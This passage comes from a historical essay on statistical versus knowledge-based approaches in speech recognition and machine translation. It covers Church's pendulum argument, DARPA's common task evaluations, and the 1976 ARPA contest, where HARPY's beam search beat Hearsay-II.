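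Dennis Klatt, also at MIT, had worked on a related problem in the 1970s. He and Kenneth Stevens asked experts to read speech from spectrograms, which are pictures of the sound. Using only the spectrograms, the experts got about a quarter of even a partial transcription wrong. Listeners must therefore fill many gaps from their knowledge of words and grammar. In 1977 Klatt concluded that a recogniser should not settle on one reading of a sound too early, because later evidence often shows which reading is right. The speech scientists' rivals were using hidden Markov models, which do roughly this by carrying forward the probabilities of several readings. These models may well have been the framework that the speech scientists lacked.

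Zue did not dispute the value of that framework. When he listed the causes of recent progress, he put statistical modelling first, followed by large collections of recordings, shared standards for testing and, as an indirect influence, faster computers. But he also had evidence that knowledge of speech helped:

- Context-dependent models of sounds, like those at IBM, had cut word errors by about half.
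- When his group classified 16 English vowels, measurements that imitate the human ear did slightly better than standard ones on clean recordings, and the advantage grew when the researchers added noise.
- On a task with 38 speech sounds, 80 measurements suggested by phonetics gave 74 percent accuracy, against 72 percent for 241 numbers that described the sound more directly.

To find the 80 measurements, a phonetician proposed a general type, such as the average frequency of the sound between two limits. The program then tried different limits on a large training set and kept the ones that separated the sounds best.

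The halved error rate is by far the most impressive of these results, and the hardest to classify. Phoneticians knew that neighbouring sounds matter, but the models contained no rule for how a rounded vowel changes a "t". They kept separate statistics for each context, all estimated from recordings. The 80 measurements drew on far more phonetic knowledge and gained two percentage points, though with a third as many numbers to process.

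IBM answered in a patent, *Method and system for natural language translation*, that experts on speech certainly exist but that formalising their knowledge had proved extremely difficult. Zue partly agreed. He called the knowledge "very spotty" and gave the length of speech sounds as an example. Length helps listeners tell sounds apart, but it also depends on neighbouring sounds, sentence structure and speaking rate, and nobody had a model that handled all of these together. He expected success to come from putting incomplete knowledge into a model and learning the model's parameters from a great deal of data. If he was right, recognisers that use facts about hearing and phonetics should beat those that learn from a plainer signal, especially in noise. His case largely fails if training on enough recordings gives the same resistance to noise.

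### Church's pendulum

Church helped bring statistics back into language research around 1990, when funding for AI had collapsed and funders wanted reliable results. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church (2011) looks back on this with some unease. The researchers who revived statistics had only wanted "a seat at the table", but twenty years later there was hardly any place in the field for people who used other methods.

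Church argued that they had succeeded by picking "low hanging fruit", meaning facts about language that show up within a few words. In a sentence such as "The man who said that the talks had failed is arriving today", "is" has to agree with "man", and any number of words can come between them. An n-gram model misses the connection when the gap is longer than its window. Church thought it had been right to ignore such cases, because attempts to handle them usually broke more sentences than they fixed, but he expected the easy gains to run out.

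Another of his examples comes from comments that AT&T's telephone operators had gathered and readers had marked as good or bad for the company. An expression like "Mickey Mouse" was bad if it described AT&T but good if it described a competitor. A program that gives each word a fixed score and adds up the scores cannot learn this, because the effect of one word depends on another. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved in 1969 that the simplest neural networks have this limitation, yet only one of the three leading textbooks that Church checked mentioned their criticism. He worried that students were learning a lot about statistical translation but very little about syntax or phonetics, and would not know what to do when the simple methods stopped improving.

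He was right about the limits of those methods. Networks with several layers can learn the "Mickey Mouse" pattern, and modern language models connect words that are thousands of words apart. He had also written that the next generation would probably find something better than n-grams. But he thought linguistics would guide them to it, and most of the people who built the new networks did not need linguistics.

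### Forecasts that have come due

Church also made a forecast for the 2010s. He divided the field's history into periods of empiricism, which looks for knowledge of language in data, and rationalism, which looks for it in theory. By his count, empiricism led in the 1950s, rationalism in the 1970s and empiricism again in the 1990s, and for the 2010s he wrote "A Return to Rationalism?" Two completed swings are little evidence for a forecast. He admitted that he had drawn the curve of these swings "to make a point", and a reviewer noted that the same rhythm would require a rationalist peak in the 1930s, which is hard to find.

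*The Case for Scalable, Data-Driven Theory* (2023) says that the return of rationalism forecast for the 2010s "did not happen". Christopher Manning, in Nautilus' *Last Words* (2017), describes 2015 as the year when deep learning hit the main language conferences with full force. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, concede that the younger generation did rebel, but with neural networks. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, had already recast the forecast as "more of a plea for inclusiveness". Sergei Nirenburg, who still backed knowledge-based translation in Knoblock's 1996 collection, had suggested swings of about thirty years, which would have brought rationalism back around 2020, a date that has also passed.

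Fashion may still be a poor guide to merit. According to Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote* (2026), Resnik told the field's main conference in July 2026 that the pendulum is broken, because power is concentrated and everyone has converged on methods that need enormous resources. If he is right, rationalism could have something to offer and still stay out of fashion.

Church also made two vaguer predictions. He expected translation research to use "richer and richer linguistic representations", and thought recognisers would soon have to deal with stress, which falls on different syllables in "politics" and "political" and changes how the "t" and "l" sound. Fifteen years later, the leading translation systems are neural networks without a hand-written grammar. Recognisers like Whisper have no separate component for stress either, though they may well have learned something about it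 from recordings.

Wilks gave no dates, but several of his claims have been overtaken. He could not imagine a purely statistical system summarising a text or answering questions, and language models now do both every day. He also doubted that any serious statistical method could translate "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall" into a language where "several" has a gender, since one has to know that people fall when they are shot. Language models now handle sentences of this kind routinely. (His own sentence is no longer a good test, because it has been in print since 1975 and a model may have read the answer.)

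The best-known limit Wilks pointed out was the three-word window. He remarked that if chains of 75,000 words were possible, generating whole novels would be trivial. Many language models can now take in more text than that when they predict the next word. They don't do this by counting word sequences, because the shortage of examples that already troubled trigram models gets far worse with every extra word. Wilks was right that counting would not scale, but he did not foresee learning methods that could use a long passage without having seen it before.

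### When every design counts as structure

Some defenders of structure do not expect linguistics to make a comeback, but they point out that data and computers have never been enough on their own, because somebody has to design the system that learns. IBM's recogniser needed a pronunciation lexicon. Brown and colleagues had to define an alignment, a set of links between the words of two sentences, before a program could learn which French words go with which English ones. Today's language models depend on attention, a calculation that sets how much weight each word gets when the model processes another.

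All of this is true, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks that scale is enough, but it is a mistake to treat it as a victory for linguistics. Hovy came close to doing so in Knoblock's collection. He counted a statistical model that merely distinguished nouns from verbs as a step towards symbolic methods, and he called the act of describing a problem and choosing symbols for it symbolic. Under a definition that broad, his forecast that all serious systems would be hybrids cannot be wrong, because building any system requires describing a problem.

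The same argument has returned with language models. King (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Rationalist-Empiricist Debate*, discusses the claim that these models vindicate rationalism because they need built-in biases to work. He replies that this depends on the kind of empiricism. The version he takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine allows built-in machinery, provided that people find out by empirical means what it is. Researchers who build the systems disagree along similar lines. In a 2018 discussion that See (2018) moderated and wrote up in *Deep learning structure and innate priors*, Manning and Yann LeCun both accepted that built-in structure was necessary, but Manning regarded it as a necessary good and LeCun as a necessary evil.

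Nirenburg observed in 1996 that the statistical methods used in translation were not specific to language, and that biologists were applying the same techniques to the human genome. His remark suggests a better test for any component, which is to ask who supplied the particular facts in it and whether it would work on another language.

| Component | What people supplied | What came from data | Use on another language |
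| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM's rule for English questions | The rule itself | The part-of-speech labels it relied on | Needs a new rule |
| Pronunciation lexicon | The sounds of each word | Little or nothing | Needs a new lexicon |
| Models of sounds in context | A list of sounds and the idea that neighbours matter | How each context changes each sound | Works with new recordings and a new list of sounds |
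| Word alignment | The idea that words in a translation correspond | Which words correspond | Works with new parallel text |
| Attention | A way to calculate weights | The numbers that determine the weights | Works unchanged, and also on images |

By this test, the question rule and the lexicon are hand-built structure, and attention is a learning method. Alignment and sounds in context fall in between but are closer to learning methods, because people supplied a general idea and nearly all the details came from the data.

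The claim that scale needs structure can be tested if "structure" means only facts about language that people enter by hand. It then predicts that a recogniser without a lexicon, or a translation system without a grammar or dictionary, will do worse than an otherwise similar system that has one, however much data both receive. If the system without them catches up, the claim is wrong about those components. If a new network design beats an old one with the same data and computation, that is evidence for better learning methods, not for grammar.

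## The view that shared tests and funders decided it

Supporters of scale and supporters of linguistic knowledge agree that statistical systems came out ahead but disagree about why. Other writers emphasize how the systems were judged. In the 1960s, researchers could describe a machine, demonstrate it on a few sentences they had chosen, and ask for more money. By the early 1990s, DARPA, the main American funder, wanted scores on recordings or texts that the researchers had never seen. These writers argue that the new tests did much to end the disputes, because such tests suited systems that learn from data. Most of these writers took part in the events, so they are well informed but not neutral.

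### John Pierce and the loss of funding

John Pierce was a senior and influential research executive at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. He had supervised the team that developed the transistor.

In 1966 he chaired ALPAC, the committee that reported to US government agencies on machine translation. It found that correcting a machine's output took slightly longer than translating from scratch and cost more. The translators who did this work found it tedious. The committee instead recommended funding computational linguistics as a science, without expecting it to improve practical translation soon, and work to improve the speed, cost and quality of human translation. Liberman says the report led the government to stop funding machine translation. Its finding about cost held up for a long time. Church and Hovy (1993), in *Good Applications for Crummy Machine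 Translation*, describe a later Canadian trial of a commercial system in which human translators were still faster, even without counting the time the machine took.

Pierce turned to speech in 1969 with "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to an acoustics journal. According to its abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces in a set of slides, the field had glamour and money, but its results had been "less glamorous". Pierce was harsher in the letter itself, where he compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline and wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour."

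Pierce thought speech recognition was close to hopeless, because people hear much less than they think and fill in the rest from memory. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, retells his example of a noisy train, where native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a general-purpose recogniser would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of language. He was right that a recogniser needs expectations about what people say, but he did not foresee how many of them a trigram model could get from counting words.

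His complaint about how researchers worked did more lasting damage. A typical researcher, he wrote, built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way. He called this work "an experience, not an experiment", since nobody learned anything definite from it.

Bell Labs stopped its research on speech recognition for several years. According to Furui, it resumed when Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, arrived. Liberman thinks Pierce's letter did even more harm than the ALPAC report, and says that most American companies and universities either left the field or kept to small problems, such as recognising single words from a known speaker. But ARPA (as DARPA was then called) started its speech understanding programme only two years after the letter, and IBM set up its group soon afterwards. ARPA's programme did little to answer Pierce's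 criticism, though, if Jelinek is right that its sponsors called it a success simply because it "met its goals".

### The common task method

DARPA started a new speech programme under Charles Wayne in the mid-1980s, in 1986 according to Liberman. AI Magazine (2020) lists Wayne as a programme manager there only from 1988, but Jelinek remembers him at DARPA in 1987. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits Wayne with the idea of building the programme around evaluation, and argues that nobody could have got funding for any other kind at the time, at least in America.

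People now call this arrangement the common task method. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, lists its parts, which fit together like this:

1. The organisers consult researchers, then publish a detailed definition of the task and a plan for the evaluation before the work begins.
2. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory for measurement, writes the scoring program and publishes it too.
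3. Every group receives the same training data, along with a smaller set of test material to practise on.
4. The organisers hold back the final test data until the evaluation, when every group runs its system on the same material and NIST scores the results.
5. The groups meet, compare scores, and explain their methods to DARPA and to one another.

Each part deals with something Pierce had complained about. A group that has not seen the test cannot choose flattering examples, and a DARPA official does not have to take a researcher's word for how well a system works. The meeting matters as much as the score, because a group that does well has to explain how. In 1991, Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* described the work as research for military applications, with an emphasis on objective evaluation.

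Translation researchers had been using much weaker measures. Church and Hovy found that many reported the size of their systems. Makoto Nagao's project in Japan, for example, announced about 900 rewriting rules for analysing sentences and a dictionary of 16,000 items, which was due to grow to 100,000. Such numbers measure a system's growth, but not whether it translates better than a different system. A purely statistical system, which has no rules, would appear to have achieved nothing by that measure. Eurotra, a large European project, left its managers to settle the evaluation procedures towards the end of each phase.

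A large shared test can also detect improvements that a demonstration would miss. Suppose that one recogniser gets 10 percent of words wrong and a new version gets 9 percent wrong. If errors are independent and each version transcribes n words of its own, chance typically shifts the difference between their scores by

√((0.10 × 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.91) / n)

With 100 words this is about four percentage points, so nobody could see a one-point improvement. With 7,000 words it is about half a point, and the improvement begins to stand out. (Real errors come in clusters, which raises the number of words needed, while testing both versions on the same recordings lowers it.)

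This mattered because, in Liberman's experience, most progress came from small improvements. He says error rates usually fell by a fixed percentage each year until they approached a floor set by the task and the quality of the data. At 10 percent a year, an error rate of 50 percent would fall to about 17 percent in ten years without any single large improvement.

Many researchers disliked the tests at first and said they felt as if they were back in first grade. But the scoring program was public and automatic, and people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. *Overview of the 1994 ARPA Human Language Technology Workshop* (Weinstein, 1994) reports that groups without DARPA funding also joined, some of them from abroad. The abstract of a conference talk (AAAS, 2011) describes a scheme that began as protection against fraud and turned out to be a very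 good way for researchers to share methods.

### Who supplied the data

The method needed large collections of speech and text, and the people whose systems learned from them pressed hardest for them. Jelinek had seen that British researchers were assembling a national collection of English and thought the United States should have something similar. In 1987 he went to see Jack Schwartz, Wayne's superior at DARPA, who immediately put Wayne in charge of organising it.

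IBM was the wrong place to keep the collection, because owners of texts would demand too much from such a rich company. Jelinek wanted a university to hold it, and in 1988 he approached colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. Wayne then called a meeting that led to the founding in 1992 of the Linguistic Data Consortium, which collects speech and text and distributes them to researchers. Liberman says Jelinek also wanted to cut his group's costs by sharing expensive resources such as dictionaries and parallel text. In 1989 IBM gave its Canadian parliamentary text, with the sentences already matched up, to an earlier collection run by the field's professional association.

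So the leader of the most prominent statistical group helped decide what DARPA would fund. This is probably the best evidence that the contests were not neutral in their design, though it does not show that anyone rigged them. The consortium also supplied its data to rule writers, and the data most helped small groups that could not have collected their own.

### Why such tests may favour systems that learn

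A group with a trainable system gets much of what it needs from the organisers. A group that writes rules can use the same recordings to find mistakes in its system, but it still has to pay experts to fix them. Hovy's estimate of twelve working years for one dictionary suggests how much work that takes.

The scoring matters too. Liberman compares the tests to a gambling game in which every program has to interpret the same ambiguous evidence and does better by playing the odds. Suppose a linguist spends a year on a construction that occurs in 5 of 1,000 test sentences. Even if the old system got all five wrong and the new one gets all five right, the share of correct sentences rises by only half a percentage point. A slightly better estimate of common word sequences could easily gain more. The test correctly measures how much each improvement helps with the average sentence, but the linguist's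 work might have led to larger improvements later.

It might also have needed ten years, and an approach that gets worse before it gets better does badly on frequent tests. Church and Liberman warn young researchers that an innovative project is a gamble, because it takes longer and often fails or isn't accepted. The safe course is to make a small change to a fashionable method. They also complain that papers offer less and less insight even as the numbers they report improve.

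Liberman adds that these effects reinforce one another. The tests favour statistical methods, which need the largest possible training sets, and that need makes shared data more valuable. After a few years, an outsider with a different idea faces a field whose data, scores and habits developed around existing methods.

The history of neural networks complicates this argument. Church and Liberman think shared benchmarks were good for them, though the argument implies that frequent testing should have helped to prolong their years out of fashion. Colleagues told the two privately that the field had been slow to accept neural networks because it had no way to check whether they were a good idea. A test may discourage work on a method that is behind, but it also makes the method hard to ignore once it is ahead. The same tests would have made a grammar-based system hard to ignore if one had overtaken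 the statistical systems. Nobody tried giving grammar-based systems equal money and more time, so it is impossible to say whether one would have done so.

### The alternative to a blind test

Without shared tests and funders, peer reviewers would have judged the systems, as they did with the IBM group's paper in 1988. The Coling reviewer who dismissed "the crude force of computers" also wrote that Weaver had already proposed a statistical approach in 1949, that everyone had recognised the idea as mistaken by 1950, and that the paper was outside the scope of the conference. The part of the review that Jelinek quotes does not mention how well the system translated.

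Jelinek calls this a rejection, but the reviewer does not seem to have kept the paper out. *Whether Something Works*, Mitchell's critical history of the period, says that IBM first presented its method and results at that conference. The review is still a good example of what a newcomer could expect when experts judged an approach by its reputation. A scoring program rates only a system's output, so what happened in 1950 would not affect the score.

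This is the best reply to the charge of bias, and I think it succeeds within its limits, because a hidden test that anyone can take is fairer than a review panel or a demonstration.

But a test can be fair to every entrant and still measure the wrong thing. Church and Hovy compared two translation systems with similar published success rates. Météo, which translated Canadian weather forecasts, had a rate of 80 percent, and Metal, which attempted unrestricted text, had between 45 and 85 percent. Météo's figure was the share of the text it handled without a translator's help, while Metal's was the share of its output that was correct. The figures therefore measured different things, on tasks of very different difficulty. Church and Hovy concluded that researchers should choose the application before the measure, and admitted that a well-chosen application is likely to make the system look good.

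### The Montreal debate of 1992

Translation researchers debated these issues at a 1992 conference in Montreal subtitled "Empiricist versus Rationalist Methods in MT". In his keynote, Robert Mercer of IBM asked whether rationalist translation was a cargo cult or just snake oil. Wilks replied with his stone soup comparison. The conference closed with a mock medieval disputation, in which the organisers asked the speakers to defend the approach they did not practise.

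Graeme Hirst and Ron Kaplan spoke for empiricism. Hirst called linguists' intuitions "inherently flaky", but he also proposed studying how translators work, not only the translations they produce. Kaplan argued that language is too large for anyone to write down, so rule-based programs fail badly on unexpected input.

Church had to argue for rationalism. He said the other side was offering a free lunch, and that "their wrong answers are quite cheap". Geoffrey Sampson, on the same side, asked why a computer should have to discover from the Canadian parliamentary record that "starred" goes with "marquées d'un astérisque", when people could tell it. Mitchell looked up the original page and found that the phrase belonged to a fixed parliamentary procedure for handling questions, so the pairing was specific to parliament, like the translation of "hear" as "bravo".

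In the exchange most relevant to testing, Hirst asked Kaplan how he could know he had succeeded if language was too complicated to understand. Kaplan's answer was to compare the system's behaviour with people's. Martin Kay, summing up, thought this would take much more than a collection of translations, and that researchers would also have to study how readers react to a text and when a translation is appropriate.

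The speakers were playing assigned parts, so their speeches are poor evidence of what they believed. But by the time of the conference, its organisers already sensed that the field was moving quickly towards statistics, while DARPA, which had started its translation programme only in late 1991, was still working out how to evaluate it. Opinion in translation therefore began to shift before DARPA's tests could have caused it, though the tests may well have hastened the change.

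### Machines compared with machines

Mitchell mainly criticises what DARPA chose to measure. The programme funded three teams, including IBM's. Their systems served different purposes and relied on human help to different degrees. George Doddington, who ran the programme, wanted to assess the "core technology", meaning the algorithms, rather than how useful a system would be in a translation office. He thought including people in the test would make it less sensitive to differences between algorithms. Also, no machine could approach the standard of professional translators, so the evaluation compared machines with each other.

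According to Mitchell, this left someone else to make up the difference in quality. One contributor to the DARPA work expected the users to be people who knew both languages but were not professional translators. Church and Hovy observed that readers accept rough translations more readily than translators do, and suggested an email program that would start by showing the meanings of individual words and gradually do more. Mitchell concludes that statistical translation succeeded partly because its developers expected users to learn to work with bad output.

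This is a fair point about how machine translation reached the public, but it does little to explain why statistical systems beat rule-based ones. Users had been putting up with bad output from rule-based systems for years, and most of the products Church and Hovy discussed were rule-based. Her criticism of the test design is stronger. A system built to assist translators may rank low in a test of the algorithm alone, even if it would save them the most time. A funder comparing algorithms needs a different test from a translation office deciding what to buy, and DARPA was paying for tests that compared algorithms.

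### What the tests cannot explain

IBM's speech group adopted statistical methods in the 1970s, long before Wayne's programme. Liberman says the group was already comparing algorithms on fixed training and test data, and that Wayne extended the idea to competition between laboratories. The shared tests therefore help to explain why the statistical approach spread, but not why it began.

In a history of data-driven speech recognition, Xiaochang Li points to a different funder for the earlier period, IBM, which needed a market for more powerful computers. That need may explain why IBM paid for the research, but it could not make the recogniser accurate, and many well-funded projects have failed.

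AI Magazine's summary of Liberman and Wayne's joint history of DARPA's language programmes credits clear numerical goals, steady funding and the common task method, but also growing collections of data, rapidly increasing computing power and better machine learning. Their account is compatible with much of what supporters of scale say. It adds that data and computers helped the field partly because shared tests let researchers find out what worked.

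### Questions that the record can help to settle

Supporters of scale describe the contests as pitting data and computation against hand-written rules. Wilks thought that the winners had borrowed some of the losers' rules, and the history of DARPA's programmes suggests that some entrants may also have had better data or a task that suited them.

Sutton expects the benefits of hand-built structure to disappear as data grows, while Zue expected knowledge of speech to remain useful alongside a great deal of data. An ordinary contest cannot settle their disagreement, because every entrant receives the same fixed amount of training data.

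Neural networks brought new designs and far more computation at about the same time, so we cannot tell from falling error rates which of the two produced the later gains. Liberman wrote in 2010 that speech recognition and translation had become useful through many small improvements in algorithms, without any major breakthrough. If that pattern continued, much of the later progress should remain when researchers hold computation constant.

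For computing power to predict ability, it has to predict test scores, across different methods as well as within one, and the scores have to predict what a system can do for its users. Church and Liberman have doubts about the second prediction, because benchmarks usually draw their training and test material from the same source, while real users do things that nobody planned for.

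## Speech recognition contests from 1971 to the early 1990s

According to the published results of the speech recognition programme that ARPA ran from 1971 to 1976, the winning system contained a grammar and pronunciation rules written by people, and it used less computation than any of its rivals. Sutton uses this programme as his speech recognition example, but describes it as a defeat of human knowledge by statistics and heavy computation. Statistical recognisers took over only in the 1980s, and that decade's contests were not designed to show why.

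### What ARPA asked for

In 1971 a study group under Allen Newell, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon, advised ARPA on what a speech programme could achieve. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned history, the first proposal was a system that would handle 10,000 words over a telephone line by 1973. The group thought three years was too short and recommended five years and easier goals.

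*The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) lists the goals ARPA adopted. By 1976, a system should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers, in a quiet room and through a good microphone, after slight tuning to each speaker. It should know 1,000 words and could rely on a "highly artificial syntax" and a narrow task. It should misinterpret fewer than 10 percent of sentences and process speech in no more than a few times the speech's duration, on a machine that performed 100 million instructions a second. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* puts the computing allowance at about 300 million instructions for each second of speech.

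The 10 percent limit applied to errors of meaning. Testers counted a sentence as correct if the system produced the same database query as a perfect transcript would have, so a misheard "the" did not count as an error. In tests of one system at the end of 1976, 19 percent of sentences had at least one wrong word, but only 9 percent led to a wrong query.

Newell's group expected success to come from knowledge. Huang and colleagues recall that the group recommended that recognisers draw on many more sources of knowledge, at six levels from the sound wave up to meaning. Every team that ARPA funded followed this advice, but the teams disagreed about how to combine the sources. IBM, the one large group that wanted to estimate everything from data, came to the meetings but did not compete, so the programme never compared recognisers that used hand-built knowledge with recognisers that did not.

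### Hearsay-II and the blackboard

Carnegie Mellon entered two systems. Hearsay-II divided knowledge of speech among separate programs. One program cut the signal into sounds, others proposed syllables and words, and others applied the grammar. The programs communicated only through a shared store of guesses, called the blackboard. Each program ran when a guess it could use appeared there, then added guesses of its own. Every guess had a rating, and a scheduler ran the most promising step first.

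The guesses made directly from the sound included only about 75 percent of the words spoken, and a correct word ranked on average between fourth and fifth among some 20 competitors. Hearsay-II therefore looked for short runs of words that made grammatical sense together, and extended these in both directions by predicting neighboring words and checking them against the signal. In one example from Erman and colleagues, a user searching a collection of articles asks "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The system also followed up "Are Reddy cited by" and "Are you regularly" before it settled on the user's words.

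Choosing which guesses to pursue made a large difference. In one experiment, Hearsay-II got 29 percent of sentences wrong when its scheduler picked the most promising steps, and 48 percent wrong when it ran every available step. The selective version also took less than half the time. But a system that pursues only the most promising guesses can drop the right one early because of a single badly pronounced sound, and never return to it.

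### HARPY and beam search

Bruce Lowerre, a graduate student, designed Carnegie Mellon's other entry, HARPY, to avoid this. He combined nearly all the knowledge into one structure before anyone spoke:

1. A program turned the grammar into a network of words, in which each path from start to finish was a permitted sentence.
2. It replaced each word with a small graph of the ways people pronounce it.
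3. It applied hand-written rules for how sounds change where two words meet.

Building HARPY's network for the 1,011-word task took 13 hours on a PDP-10 computer. The network had 15,000 nodes, each standing for a speech sound. To recognise a sentence, HARPY only had to find the path through the network whose sounds best matched the recording.

It did this with beam search, which works through the recording from left to right, one segment of sound at a time. At each segment, the program extends every surviving path to the nodes that can follow and adds a score for how well each node matches the sound. It then discards every path whose total falls too far below the best. If the best path scores 90 and the permitted gap is 15, paths that score 88 and 78 survive and one that scores 70 is discarded. The path at 78 can still win if later sounds fit it better. The program keeps few paths when one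 is clearly ahead, but it keeps more and slows down when many score about the same. HARPY typically matched only about 3 percent of the network, or some 450 nodes, against each segment.

HARPY was built partly by hand and partly from data. Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes semi-automatic techniques for learning pronunciations and the typical form of each sound from recordings. Each speaker supplied only 20 to 30 training sentences, a tiny amount by later standards, so a large collection of speech did not decide the 1976 contest.

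### The results of 1976

Four systems took part in the final evaluation. Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company, entered HWIM, which stood for "Hear What I Mean", and the System Development Corporation (SDC) entered the fourth. Erman and colleagues reproduce the results from a 1979 survey:

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Sentences misinterpreted | Million instructions per second of speech |
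| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HARPY | 184 | 3 men, 2 women | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 man | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 men | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC's system | 54 | 1 man | 105 | 76% | 92 |

The branching factor is the average number of words that the grammar allows next. Hearsay-II has two figures because its team tested it with two grammars, one simple and one more complex.

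HARPY was the only system that clearly met ARPA's goals, using about a tenth of the computation allowed. According to KubeDojo, it ran 80 times slower than speech on a machine that performed 0.35 million instructions a second, so a typical sentence took three or four minutes.

HWIM and SDC's system did much worse, but they had harder tests, so the ranking can't be taken as a judgment of their designs alone. HWIM answered questions about a travel budget, a task nobody ran HARPY on. Wolf, in *Voice Technology and BBN*, gives "Cancel Jerry's trip to the ASA meeting" as a typical request. HWIM's grammar allowed six times as many next words as HARPY's, and neither HWIM nor SDC's system had any training sentences from its speakers.

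Even the branching factor is a poor guide to how much harder these tests were. Jelinek called it a false measure, because it is an ordinary average. His group at IBM replaced it with perplexity, which is

PP = 2^H

where H is the entropy, the average number of bits of information in each word. Suppose that a grammar allows only one word at half of its choice points and 65 equally likely words at the other half. Its branching factor is (1 + 65)/2, or 33. Its perplexity is √(1 × 65), or about 8, which reflects the fact that the recogniser cannot go wrong at half of the points. Hearsay-II's own results show the problem. On one set of 34 sentences it misinterpreted 11.8 percent with the full vocabulary of 1,011 words, but 20.6 percent with only 250 words and a looser grammar, even though the looser grammar offered fewer choices on average.

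That leaves HARPY and Hearsay-II, which shared a task, a grammar and the program that turned the signal into sounds. HARPY was probably more accurate, but the test scores are weak evidence of this. Hearsay-II's 9 percent error rate comes from 2 mistakes in 22 sentences, and with so few sentences chance typically moves the figure by about six percentage points, more than the gap between the two systems. Reddy gives better evidence, reporting that Hearsay-II, with the simple grammar, misinterpreted 16 percent of about 100 sentences that the team had already used for training. A system should do better on such sentences than on new ones. HARPY was certainly faster, as Reddy says that Hearsay-II took 2 to 20 times as long.

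### Why HARPY won

Erman and colleagues, who had built the losing system, Hearsay-II, attributed HARPY's higher accuracy to three things. The first was that its search took little computation. Because most of the work had been done in advance, HARPY could keep a path alive through several badly matched sounds, where Hearsay-II had to decide early. This partly supports Sutton, since search is one of his two general methods and the system that searched more widely won. But HARPY examined more possibilities with a third of the computation. The improvement came from organising the search better, and a faster computer would not have produced it.

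HARPY also had better rules for the places where words meet. Erman and colleagues call this an accident of how the two projects developed, and see no reason why Hearsay-II could not have used the same rules. One of the winner's advantages was therefore better hand-built structure, the opposite of what one would expect from Sutton's account.

Finally, HARPY had undergone far more testing and adjustment than Hearsay-II or HWIM. Its team had fixed the design earlier, whereas the other two systems went through major changes late in the programme. Each test run of HARPY also took little computation, so the team could do more of them. The computation needed for each trial limited what a group could try during development, an effect of computing power that the table does not capture.

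Reddy, who led the group behind both systems, doubted that the architecture had been decisive. He thought that even Hearsay-I, the group's first system from 1972, could have met ARPA's goals with the knowledge of speech sounds available five years later. He gave most of the credit to building a series of throwaway systems and learning from each. A designer faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 options each, which by his estimate made between one million and 100 million possible systems, far too many to reason through on paper. He also called speech one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate. A grammar rules out most word sequences before the machine processes them, so hand-built knowledge substituted for computation on the small computers of the 1970s.

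### Was Dragon the real winner?

In his 2009 lecture, however, Jelinek called Dragon "clearly the best" of the programme's recognisers and HARPY only the best of those built from templates and hand-written rules. Jim Baker had built Dragon at Carnegie Mellon and first demonstrated it in April 1974. It was one of the first recognisers to treat speech as a hidden Markov model. Like HARPY after it, Dragon put its knowledge into one network, but it attached a probability to each step from one state to the next and searched every path.

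Sutton was right about Dragon if he was comparing it with Hearsay-I. Dragon used a statistical model and more computation, and ran 5 to 10 times slower than Hearsay-I, which used a collection of knowledge modules. Over a range of tasks, Dragon got 51 percent of sentences wrong, against 69 percent for Hearsay-I.

Lowerre then studied which features of the two systems mattered. For his own system, HARPY, he kept Dragon's single network and its method of postponing decisions, but dropped the full search and the transition probabilities. Dragon was not among the four systems evaluated in 1976, and it would have had difficulty meeting the limit on computation. HARPY used 28 million instructions per second of speech while matching about 3 percent of its network. If matching accounted for most of that computation, a full search of the same network would have needed around 900 million, three times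 what ARPA allowed.

Jelinek also seems to have confused two programmes. His examples of the ARPA task include "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?", which he says came from a "Resource Management" grammar. The 1976 task at Carnegie Mellon was document retrieval. Resource management, with its questions about ships, was the test DARPA used in the late 1980s. Jelinek puts the grammar's perplexity at 2, whereas *The SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and colleagues, 1989) gives 60 for the grammar SPHINX used on the resource management task. He may have combined the ships of the 1980s task with the very restrictive grammar of the 1970s one. He had seen both programmes at first hand, since *Speech Recognition* (Baumann, 1986), the proceedings of a DARPA workshop, lists him and Lowerre among four invited reviewers. His judgement of Dragon may therefore be about which approach had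 a future, rather than about any scores from the 1970s.

Huang, Baker and Reddy offer a third version. They group Dragon, HARPY and the later SPHINX as systems based on "joint global optimization", in contrast to Hearsay's semi-independent modules. They mean that a recogniser should choose sounds, words and grammar together, by finding the best complete path, instead of settling each separately. This describes well what the three systems shared, but Huang, Baker and Reddy also say that all three represented each level of knowledge as a hidden Markov process. Shortly after the programme ended, Reddy had written that the systems after Dragon "do not use the Markov Model". One can reconcile the two statements by treating HARPY as a Markov model in which every permitted step is equally likely. Such a model has the form of a statistical recogniser, but nobody estimated how often one word or sound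 follows another.

### Tangora and learned probabilities

IBM's group had different aims from the start and, as Erman and colleagues noted at the time, relied little on the strong grammatical and task constraints that ARPA's teams exploited. Users of its dictation system, Tangora, had to pause between words but could say them in any order, because the trigram model ruled out no sequence. This removed a serious obstacle, since Reddy had warned that HARPY's method would be hard to extend to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words and to more complex grammars. *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System* (Bahl, Brown and colleagues, 1988) reported that Tangora handled 20,000 words in real time and needed only about 20 minutes of speech from each new user.

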